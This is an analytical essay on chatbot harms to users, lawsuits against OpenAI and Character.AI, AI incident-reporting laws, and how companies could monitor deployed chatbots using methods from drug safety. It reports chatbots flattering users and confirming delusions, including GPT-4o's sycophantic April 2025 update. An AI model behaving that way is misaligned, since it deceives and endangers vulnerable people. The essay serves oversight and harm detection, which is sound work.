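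Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. In October 2025, after more families had sued, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company gave up some of its most devoted users by doing this, but only a year after Garcia sued.

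Governments have since put more legal pressure on AI companies. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general urged more than a dozen companies to strengthen their safeguards against sycophancy and delusional outputs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit*. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 argue that it engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust. They are seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

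Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It also notes that the states are using a legal strategy that won $942 million from Meta. That amount is about five weeks of the revenue OpenAI expected from ChatGPT in 2025, enough to change the calculation at the start of this section.

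### Whether lawsuits discourage looking

Liability can also have the opposite effect. Courts generally treat a company more harshly if it knew about a danger. In California, for example, a jury can award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, if a company consciously disregarded people's safety. Jay Edelson, who represents several of the families, makes OpenAI's knowledge central to his case: "They had knowledge that their chatbot was killing people." OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, too, the families' central allegation is that OpenAI's staff had read the warning.

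A company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to search for problems, or at least not to write about them, because any memo in which an employee worries about a chatbot could become evidence in court. OpenAI's statements about sycophancy were unusually frank, and Florida's complaint against the company, filed in June 2026, quotes one of them as evidence, according to PPC Land. The state also accuses OpenAI of "suppressing internal safety warnings" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The same month, 42 states demanded the company's records on sycophancy and on how it keeps users engaged (eWeek, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*).

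The best-known evidence that companies stop looking for harm comes from social media. In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings alleging that Meta halted a research project because it found that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed and lonely. Meta says it stopped the project because the study's method was flawed.

This effect is probably limited, because ignorance is a poor defence in product cases. Courts usually ask what a competent manufacturer should have known. A company that never tested its chatbot for a danger described in published research since 2021 would have trouble arguing that nobody could have expected it.

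Judges have also considered whether companies will avoid repairing faults because a repair might look like an admission. American courts usually do not let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof of negligence. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's supreme court allowed such evidence in claims that a product was defective. It reasoned that a mass manufacturer would not leave a fault in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one jury from hearing about a repair. That seems right when everybody already knows about the fault. It is less convincing when applied to research, since a company that never investigates won't find the faults it would need to repair.

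Some evidence from medicine suggests that admitting mistakes can reduce legal claims. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims then fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell by almost two-thirds. The study had no control group, and claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of the period. The hospitals also did more than OpenAI did, because they offered money along with an apology.

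OpenAI's behaviour doesn't fit the pessimistic theory very well. It published its estimates of psychosis, suicidal planning and emotional attachment among its users in October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued. The lawsuits seem to have pushed it to measure more, perhaps because it needed to show it was taking the problem seriously. But nobody outside the company can see which studies it decided not to start, so this evidence is bound to make its record look better than it is.

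### Reporting duties in December 2026

A legal duty to report could reduce the advantage of staying silent, because every company would have to report. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws requiring companies to report AI incidents. The table lists the main duties as of December 2026, along with California's SB 243, which requires an annual count rather than a report of each incident.

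| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health and other serious incidents linked to a "high-risk" AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, where the EU's AI Office is the supervisor | In practice, December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
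| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
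| California, SB 243 | How often a companion chatbot referred users to crisis services, and the operator's procedures for suicidal users | Once a year | Users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | January 1, 2026; annual reports from July 1, 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same incidents as SB 53 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 1, 2027 |

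The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the main start date by 16 months. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, or as safety components in products such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not delay the reporting duty in Article 73, but it did delay the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so for now the duty applies to almost nothing. Systems already on the market by the new date will be exempt unless their makers change them substantially, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

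Under another change in the Omnibus, any Article 73 report will go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national regulator when one company makes both the model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The office can fine a company for not reporting, and can add daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover until it complies with an order.

The duty for powerful general-purpose models is already in force. Their makers must "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents, according to the consolidated law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. The code gives companies ten days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, counted from when they learn that their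 model was involved.

The American laws are aimed at disasters. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of critical safety incident under California's SB 53, including injury or death after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law limits that term to certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage in a single incident. New York first planned a different definition but then adopted California's.

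The fines differ even more than the deadlines. A 3% fine on $10 billion of revenue would be $300 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which is less than ChatGPT was expected to earn in an hour.

### The GPT-4o case under these laws

None of these duties was in force in the spring of 2025, so they did not require OpenAI to report anything. A more useful question is what would have happened if they had all applied.

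These laws would not have required anyone to report the March emails, the testers' unease about HH, or the flattery itself. The emails described no injury, and every one of the laws except SB 243 requires either harm or a narrow kind of catastrophic danger.

The American incident laws would still not have covered the hospital stays and deaths that came to light later, because those happened one at a time and nobody had stolen GPT-4o or lost control of it. Article 73 of the EU AI Act would not have covered them either, because a general chatbot is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

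SB 243 might have produced some useful figures if a court accepted that ChatGPT is a "companion chatbot". The law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship, but exempts some that businesses use only for work. The annual total would have included the referrals that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine, but only as a tiny part of a very large number published long after his death. A user who believed he had discovered a world-changing formula might not have been counted.

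That leaves the EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models, which could cover a death or a serious mental health crisis. It would not have covered GPT-4o until August 2027, because the law gives models released before August 2025 two extra years to comply. OpenAI retired GPT-4o before that date. If a new model caused the same harm in Europe today, its maker would probably have to report it.

Even then, the company decides whether there is anything to report, because the duty applies only if it accepts that its model probably contributed to the harm. OpenAI denies this in the Raine case. A plaintiff in San Francisco could use a report to regulators in Brussels as evidence, so the company's lawyers would have reason to read the evidence narrowly. The deadlines also start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, which may never happen if it doesn't look for incidents.

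European law partly addresses this. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the code of practice and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems also require companies to monitor their products after release, although neither specifies how companies should analyse the data they collect. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on what a monitoring plan for high-risk systems should contain.

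## Monitoring designs that escalate weak evidence sooner

Anyone who writes a monitoring plan has to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. Doctors face the same question when a test leaves them unsure whether a patient is ill. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a simple rule for answering it, and *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) made that rule easier to use at the bedside.

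### When a doubtful warning justifies a response

The rule weighs two possible mistakes. A company that responds to a warning with nothing behind it pays *c*, the cost of a needless response. A company that ignores a real problem pays *m*, the cost of a miss. If *p* is the probability that the problem is real, responding wastes (1 − *p*) × *c* on average and doing nothing costs *p* × *m*. Responding is therefore cheaper when

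*p > c / (c + m)*

Take a fault that will do 50 units of harm if nobody deals with it. Reading some of the affected conversations might cost one unit of staff time, so it is worth doing once the probability passes 1/51, or about 2%. Withdrawing the whole version might cost 25 units, half as much as the fault itself, and is worth doing only above 33%. A warning can be much too weak to justify a withdrawal and still justify an afternoon's reading, so a company needs a ladder of responses with a threshold for each rung:

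| Response | Cost if needless | Cost of a miss | Worth doing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the conversations in question | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Assign someone to test for the fault | 3 | 50 | 6% |
| Pause a release or limit a feature | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Withdraw the version | 25 | 50 | 33% |

These figures are invented, and real managers would argue about them. Nixon and colleagues avoid the need for them by starting from the probability of a fault and asking how much worse a miss would have to be than a needless response to justify responding. At a probability of 20%, a miss would have to be at least four times as bad. If OpenAI's managers had taken the testers' unease about the April 2025 update to mean a 20% chance of a serious fault, they could have asked whether releasing a bad version was at least four times as bad as delaying a good one. It probably was, if the delay was only a week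 or two.

The same formula helps explain why companies wait. If a company bears only a tenth of the harm, *m* falls from 50 to 5 for the company, and its threshold for a withdrawal rises from 33% to 83%.

A check belongs at the lowest level of escalation only if its result can change what the company does. A check that reveals only half of real faults prevents half as much harm as one that reveals them all, so the threshold for running it roughly doubles, to 4%.

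The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which manages the World Health Organization's database of drug side effects, uses a ladder of this kind. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* describes its three steps. Software screens the database for suspicious pairs of drugs and symptoms. Staff then briefly review each pair and drop those that are already well known or have an obvious innocent explanation. Experts fully assess only the remaining pairs, reading the individual reports and the medical literature.

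A weak warning can also stay at a low escalation level indefinitely. Abraham and colleagues suggest a persistence check for AI incidents, which would flag any problem that remains in a worrying phase through several consecutive reviews.

### How weak reports add up

Suppose staff give a suspected fault a 1% chance of being real before anyone complains, and a complaint is three times as likely to arrive if the fault is real than if it isn't. To update the probability, they convert it to odds of 1 to 99 and multiply the odds by three for each independent complaint.

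| Independent reports | Odds | Probability that the fault is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% |

Each of these reports is weak evidence alone, but on the invented ladder the first would justify reading the conversations and the fourth would justify a withdrawal. In practice, somebody should have read the conversations long before the fourth report. If the first reading would catch nine out of ten real faults and finds nothing, the probability of a fault drops from 3% to about 0.3%, which becomes the starting point for assessing the next report.

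A reviewer who judges each report separately never puts the probability of a real problem above 3%. This is one way a company can dismiss five credible warnings while each dismissal looks reasonable.

Multiplying the odds this way works only if the reports are independent. A copied screenshot barely changes the odds, and a report from someone who read about the problem and went looking for it changes them more, but less than an independent report would. If the first report multiplies the odds by three and the next four multiply them by only 1.2 each, the five reports raise the probability to 6% instead of 71%.

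The result also depends on the multiplier of three, and no AI company has published such a figure. A company could estimate it from its own closed cases by checking how often a given kind of complaint turned out to be right. A detailed report from a psychiatrist presumably deserves a higher multiplier than an angry one-line message.

People who want to mislead a company can make copied reports look independent. In 2021 Meta removed a network of accounts in Vietnam that had sent hundreds, sometimes thousands, of false complaints against critics of the government to get them banned. A rival or a group of angry users could use the same tactic against a new version of a chatbot. Shared wording, new accounts and a burst of reports within an hour are signs of coordination, but real victims also organise and may copy a template, so staff should interpret these signs carefully. A company can accept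 the risk of being fooled at the lowest level of escalation, where a false campaign wastes only an afternoon. It should check the evidence itself before it bans anyone or withdraws anything.

### Cumulative alarms

Complaints also arrive in a steady trickle about all sorts of things, and the early sign of trouble may be a slightly larger trickle. A fixed limit, such as an alarm at six complaints in a week, takes no account of earlier weeks. A *cumulative sum alarm* keeps a running score instead. To detect a rise from two reports a week to four, staff would update the score *S* every week with the formula

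*S = max(0, S + x·ln 2 − 2)*

where *x* is the week's count and ln 2 is about 0.69. The added amount measures how much better the count fits a rate of four than a rate of two. Three or more reports raise the score, and two or fewer lower it. The score cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't offset a later rise. Here the alarm goes off when the score passes 3:

| Week | Reports | Change in score | Score |
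|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 4 | +0.77 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 5 | +1.47 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 4 | +0.77 | 3.09 |

The cumulative alarm goes off in the fourth week, while the fixed limit of six never does.

This example makes the method look slightly better than it is. If the rate doubles and the reports are independent, a week with six or more will usually occur soon, and both alarms take between four and five weeks on average to go off. The cumulative alarm does give fewer false alarms. When the rate stays at two, it goes off about once every 114 weeks, compared with about once every 60 for the fixed limit. Raising the fixed limit to seven would make its false alarms rarer than the cumulative alarm's, but it would then take about nine weeks to detect the doubling.

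Designers usually choose the threshold by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. *Mobile Phone–based Infectious Disease Surveillance System, Sri Lanka*, which tracked reports from vets, set its alarm to go off falsely once a year. An AI company would watch many kinds of complaint. If it watched 500, each with a false alarm every 114 weeks, it would get four or five false alarms a week. One small team could handle that, but probably not ten times as many. In the studies of prescribing software that Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed, doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety warnings.

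Farmers have tried cumulative alarms for bird flu. In *Effective thresholds for reporting suspicions and improve early detection of avian influenza*, alarms based on deaths and egg production wrongly flagged more than 60% of healthy flocks. Requiring a second measure to confirm the first alarm reduced that to under 10%, but delayed detection by one or two days.

Harm may fall after an alarm for reasons unrelated to the alarm. English hospitals receive a letter when a cumulative alarm detects unusually many deaths. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, the relative risk of death was 38% lower a month after an alert and 52% lower after six months. But most of the fall came before a hospital could have received the letter and changed anything. About one alert in five could have been due to chance, and an unusually bad month is usually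 followed by better ones even if nobody acts. The researchers found it hard to tell whether the alerts had any effect. An AI company that sees complaints fall after an alarm could just as easily credit a fix that did nothing.

An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* applied the method to a maternity unit where 27 babies in a year scored poorly on a health check at birth, ten more than expected. It advises investigators to first check that the data are accurate. For a chatbot, staff would also have to adjust the expected rate as use grows, or growth alone would trigger alarms.

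### Comparing complaints about different versions

When a company releases a new version of an AI system, it may not know how many people use it for each purpose. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with new medicines, so they compare the reports about one product with the reports about others. One such comparison, the *proportional reporting ratio*, is the share of one product's reports that mention a given problem, divided by the same share for all other products.

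Suppose a company has received 400 complaints about a new version of its chatbot, and 12 of them (3%) describe the chatbot confirming a delusion. Of 6,000 complaints about other versions, 30 (0.5%) do. Twelve complaints would hardly stand out among 6,400, but 3% is six times the share for other versions.

Small numbers can produce a high ratio by chance, so drug safety specialists usually also require a minimum number of cases and a minimum chi-squared value, which measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. The alarm rule in *Pharmacovigilance study on old drugs repurposed for rare diseases across different indications* requires at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. The invented example meets this rule, with a chi-squared value of about 36.

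The ratio has the great advantage of needing no figures on use, but it can come out too high or too low. If 2,000 more people complain that the new version is cold, the 12 complaints about delusions become 0.5% of the total and the ratio falls to 1, even though the danger hasn't changed. Specialists call this masking, and it could easily have happened after the release of GPT-5, when users were angry about its tone. When there is a flood of complaints about one subject, staff can guard against masking by recalculating the ratio without them.

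Manipulation is also easy. At the usual rate of 0.5%, two of the 400 complaints would mention delusions. Four more such reports from people acting together would raise the ratio to about 3 and satisfy all three conditions.

A person or program first has to sort the complaints by subject, and will make mistakes. *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing* tested how much these mistakes matter, using complaints about pain from surgical mesh. The researchers created 1,000 versions of the data with plausible sorting errors. The alarm still went off in every version, though sometimes on a different date. With the proportional reporting ratio, it came earlier than in the original data in 28.6% of versions and later in less than 2%. Earlier detection came with more false alarms.

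### How well the methods work for medicines

The best test is the European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), which re-examined reports received between 2003 and 2007 to test whether the proportional reporting ratio would have revealed known side effects sooner. During that time, regulators had added 405 medically important reactions to the official information on 191 medicines.

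| Result of the statistical screening | Reactions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier than regulators' usual methods | 217 | 53.6% |
| Later | 79 | 19.6% |
| Not at all during the study | 109 | 26.9% |

When the screening found a reaction sooner, it did so by an average of 2.45 years. Staff would have had to assess 1,561 alarms, or 7.2 for every reaction found sooner. That work seems well worth the extra warning. But more than a quarter of the reactions never set off an alarm, and the study concluded that regulators should use the statistics alongside their other methods, not instead of them.

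The study also tested the method on side effects that had turned out to be real, and it looked only at medicines. An AI company can conclude from it at most that a crude ratio, calculated from voluntary complaints, can sometimes flag a problem years before experts do.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) sets aside most of the potential drug safety signals it examines. Its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) covers a database of 31.2 million reports, which describe 17.9 million separate cases once follow-up reports are combined. In 2025 the agency examined 1,201 potential signals in detail and passed 33 confirmed signals to its safety committee, or about one in 36. The committee also assessed 27 confirmed signals from member states, and 26 of the 60 led to changes in the official information on a medicine.

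Companies' own contributions look weaker. Under a trial that ran from 2018 to 2025, drug companies sent European regulators 61 separate notices of signals, and regulators confirmed one. (Companies also report safety problems in other ways, so this doesn't measure everything they found.)

The choice of threshold seems to matter more than the choice of statistical measure. A five-year European research project compared many measures and found them equally effective, according to EMA's *Good Signal Detection Practices* (2016). The threshold determined how early staff learned of a problem, how many alarms they received and how many people they needed.

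Sceptics in the industry point to false alarms that caused public worry. In *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, Hammad, Naylor and colleagues (2025) cite early reports that linked cholesterol-lowering statins to ALS, a fatal nerve disease. Later studies found no increased risk. They add that press coverage and lawsuits bring in more reports, and that alarms become less reliable as a drug gets older and reports accumulate. They work for the drug company Takeda, which has an interest in fewer alarms, but the statin example is real.

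COVID-19 vaccines provided a harder test. Regulators asked manufacturers to compare the number of reported illnesses with the number expected without a vaccine. Serradell, Fretta and colleagues (2025), who also work for the manufacturers, report in *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* that these comparisons found no new safety concern during the pandemic, despite the effort involved. One reason was that some illnesses had no known background rate. For example, a rare combination of blood clots and low platelets had been recognised too recently for anyone to say how many cases to expect. "AI psychosis" also had no known background rate in early 2025.

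*Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* notes that drug safety signals still often start with people reading individual reports, sometimes with software suggesting which ones to read. This is an argument for chatbot companies to employ a few experienced readers as well as statisticians.

### What AI companies are known to use

Formulas help only if the evidence reaches them and somebody acts on the result. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson treats accidents as failures of control, which happen when feedback to the people in charge is missing, wrong or late. Popchanovska and colleagues apply her model to AI incidents and conclude that a company's denials can prolong the harm by blocking that feedback.

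The designs below are meant to keep feedback from being missed or discounted. AI companies publish little about their internal procedures, so the last column shows only what outsiders knew in 2026. A company may well do more in private.

| Design | What it involves | Known use by AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Staff read conversations chosen at random, with no fixed list of harms | No regular programme known; OpenAI has measured harms already on its list |
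| Grouping of conversations | Software sorts conversations by subject and shows staff summaries | Anthropic, with a tool called Clio |
| Account-level review | Staff or software judge a user's messages together | OpenAI, for accounts that its software has flagged |
| Staged release | A new version goes to a few users first | OpenAI, which also promised an opt-in test phase for some updates |
| Deadline for an answer | Whoever gives a warning gets a decision by a fixed date | None known for users |
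| Named owner | One person is responsible for each case | Anthropic created a "Responsible Scaling Officer" for catastrophic risks; none known for ordinary cases |
| Written reason for closing | Whoever closes a case records why | None known |
| Staff route | Employees can take a concern past the product team | OpenAI has published a policy; California law requires a route at the largest developers |

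### Looking for harms that nobody has listed

Reading a random sample of conversations can reveal harms that nobody thought to create a classifier or complaint category for. In March 2025, a reader with no checklist might have noticed that a chatbot was telling people they were prophets, even though the company had no category for it.

Medicine has good evidence that this kind of reading finds what voluntary reports miss. David Classen and colleagues (2011) had reviewers check 795 patient records from three American hospitals, looking more closely when they saw clues such as a drug being stopped suddenly. Together, the methods they compared found 393 injuries caused by treatment. The record review found 354 of them, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found four.

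A random sample will usually miss anything very rare, such as planned violence. If staff read 3,000 random conversations and find no example of a harm, they can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At ten minutes per conversation, this takes 500 hours. It also lets strangers read the private conversations of people who have given no cause for suspicion, so a company would have to remove names and tightly restrict who reads them.

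Anthropic's tool is designed to avoid that intrusion. *Clio* (2024) describes how a language model first extracts features of each conversation, such as its subject. Software turns these into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then groups conversations with similar numbers. Other models summarize each group and arrange the groups into a hierarchy, so staff can browse subjects without opening conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81.

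Anthropic has described how Clio exposed a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam. The pattern across accounts broke the rules, even though no single conversation did.

However, Clio's privacy protection is a weakness for early warning, because it drops groups with few conversations or few users, and a new harm starts with few cases. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of the cut-off. Among 100,000 conversations, a harm that affects one in 10,000 would appear only about ten times, so Clio would discard it. The company can solve this by analysing more conversations. With 500,000, it could expect about 50 cases, and the run would cost about $244. For a harm that affects one conversation in a million, it would need 50 million conversations, at roughly $24,400. That is still a small sum for a large AI company, but this works only if the software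 recognises the cases as similar and groups them.

Clio removes personal details, and a model then grades each summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy, but *CLIOPATRA* shows that private information can still be extracted from the summaries. Lowering the cut-off to find rarer harms would presumably increase that risk.

Searching more widely also brings diminishing returns. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* describes how Germany's public health institute tested two ways of searching the news for disease outbreaks. A narrow search returned 1,138 articles containing 15 of the 20 signals that mattered, while a broad one returned 35,546 articles containing 16. Staff would have had to screen 31 times as many articles for one more signal. The four signals that neither search could find came from restricted official sources, which suggests that a company may gain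 more from direct contact with psychiatrists or the police than from reading more posts on X.

### Reviewing an account over time

Account-level review is meant to catch harm that builds up over weeks. The flags on Adam Raine's messages allegedly rose from two or three a week to more than 20. A cumulative alarm set to detect a rise from two to four flags a week would add almost 12 to its score in a week with 20 flags, so it would have gone off well before the flags reached their peak rate.

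Setting such an alarm for every user is harder. If a million users each draw two flags in an ordinary week, a threshold of 3 would produce nearly 9,000 false alarms a week. Raising it to 5.3 would reduce that to roughly 900, but would delay detecting a doubling in a user's flags by about three weeks, which may be too long for a person in danger. The ladder helps because a low threshold can trigger a gentler response from the chatbot and a higher one can bring in a human reviewer.

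Researchers have begun to build software that could supply the scores. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Its free tool uses a language model to look for 28 kinds of behaviour, such as a chatbot claiming to be conscious. The tool scores every message from 0 to 10 and usually requires a 7 to count a match, but requires a 9 for the most serious categories to avoid false accusations. It classified 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking.

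The tool agreed with human readers only moderately, though about as well as the readers agreed with each other (0.57 against 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Moore and colleagues built it to describe known cases, not to find new ones. Everyone in the study had been harmed, so nobody knows how often the tool would flag an ordinary novelist or a religious user.

A smaller experiment shows how sensitive such systems are to their thresholds. In *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), a model read 30 invented conversations turn by turn and voted five times on whether the user was forming a one-sided emotional attachment. Ten of the conversations did contain one, and the system found all ten under every rule. The errors were all false alarms:

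| Votes needed to block a conversation | Harmless conversations wrongly blocked |
|---|---|
| All five | 0 of 20 |
| Three of five | 6 of 20 |
| Any one | 12 of 20 |

Most of the mistakes involved a chatbot flattering a user who showed no attachment to it. The perfect score for unanimity means little, because the same company's model wrote and judged the conversations. Five votes from one model are also closer to copies than to independent reports, since the model is likely to make the same mistake each time. The method also processed about ten times as much text as an ordinary chatbot. To reduce this, the researchers suggest using smaller models, or taking extra votes only when a conversation looks risky.

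Account-level review is also the most intrusive of these designs. A running score for delusional thinking is in effect a psychiatric record that the user never agreed to, and a hacker, a court or an abusive relative with the password might get hold of it. A company can reduce the danger by deleting old scores and keeping them away from its advertising and product teams.

### Releasing a new version in stages

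A staged release limits how many people a fault can reach before anyone notices it. In April 2025, OpenAI moved all its users to the flattering update within two days. If it had held the update at 5% of users for a week, the other 95% would never have used that version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI moved users gradually to keep the service stable.

The pause between stages helps only if somebody uses it to look for harm. OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group of users and learned that they liked it. Each stage needs its own questions, such as whether the share of complaints about delusions has risen, and a rule written in advance for when to stop. Otherwise the managers who want to release the version will decide what counts as a bad result.

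Some harms also develop too slowly for a staged rollout to catch. Allan Brooks's delusion lasted about three weeks, so a company that moves to the next stage after a few days would miss a case like his. The company could keep a small group of users on the old version for two or three months and compare them with users of the new one, though this would delay improvements for the small group. OpenAI planned to invite volunteers for its opt-in phase, but volunteers are probably more experienced with chatbots and less vulnerable than the public.

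### Making someone decide

OpenAI replied to Jane Doe's abuse notice within a day, but she says nothing followed. Any deadline has to apply to deciding how to act on a notice, because a deadline for replying would not have helped her.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in other companies' software, has shown that deadlines can work. It gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details. By its own count, companies took an average of about 80 days to fix a flaw in 2018 and 52 in 2021. Other things changed in those years too, so the deadline may not explain all of the improvement. The deadline also has force only because publication follows. If an AI company sets its own deadline with no penalty for missing it, staff may meet it by closing difficult cases as "no issue found".

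A named owner prevents a case from getting lost between teams, as Doe's seems to have been between support and safety. European drug regulators assign owners in advance. They have divided 1,695 active substances among the member states, and one lead state must monitor the reports on each. There is no good measurement of how much this helps. An owner can have too many cases or leave the company, and one who reports to the product's manager has a reason to overlook problems. Italy addresses this conflict of interest by separating the jobs. *Signal management and risk minimization strategy* describes how regional centres and the medicines agency examine each case, a separate commission of experts endorses their conclusion, and the agency enters the signal in a European tracking system.

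If reviewers write down why they closed each case, staff can later find the ones that should be reopened. When OpenAI loosened its criteria for going to the police, a note such as "no target or date" on each closed case would have let staff search for the cases that the new criteria covered. In drug regulation, the European Medicines Agency's safety committee publishes its minutes and its recommendations on signals every month. Companies have a reason to avoid such records, since plaintiffs can demand them. Tired reviewers may also paste in the same sentence every time, which a supervisor can discourage by rereading a random few notes each week.

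The last design is for employees who think the product team is wrong. The US State Department has had one since 1971, when it created a "dissent channel" for diplomats who disagreed with policy on Vietnam. Messages go to the secretary of state's policy planning staff, who normally have to give a full reply within 30 to 60 working days. On July 13, 2021, 23 embassy staff in Kabul used the channel to warn that the city could fall soon after American troops left. The warning reached senior officials within days, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken read it, but the channel could not ensure that they gave it enough weight. Kabul fell on August 15, when the evacuation the staff had asked for was not nearly complete.

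Such routes also attract personal grievances and complaints from people who lost arguments about policy, and somebody senior has to spend time separating those from real warnings. Employees may not trust the promise of confidentiality either, particularly in a small team where only two or three people could have known the facts.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to let staff report dangers anonymously. The developer must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on its investigation, and must show the reports to its directors and senior officers at least once a quarter. The channel covers only catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53, so a tester who thought that a new version of ChatGPT felt slightly off would have no right to use it.
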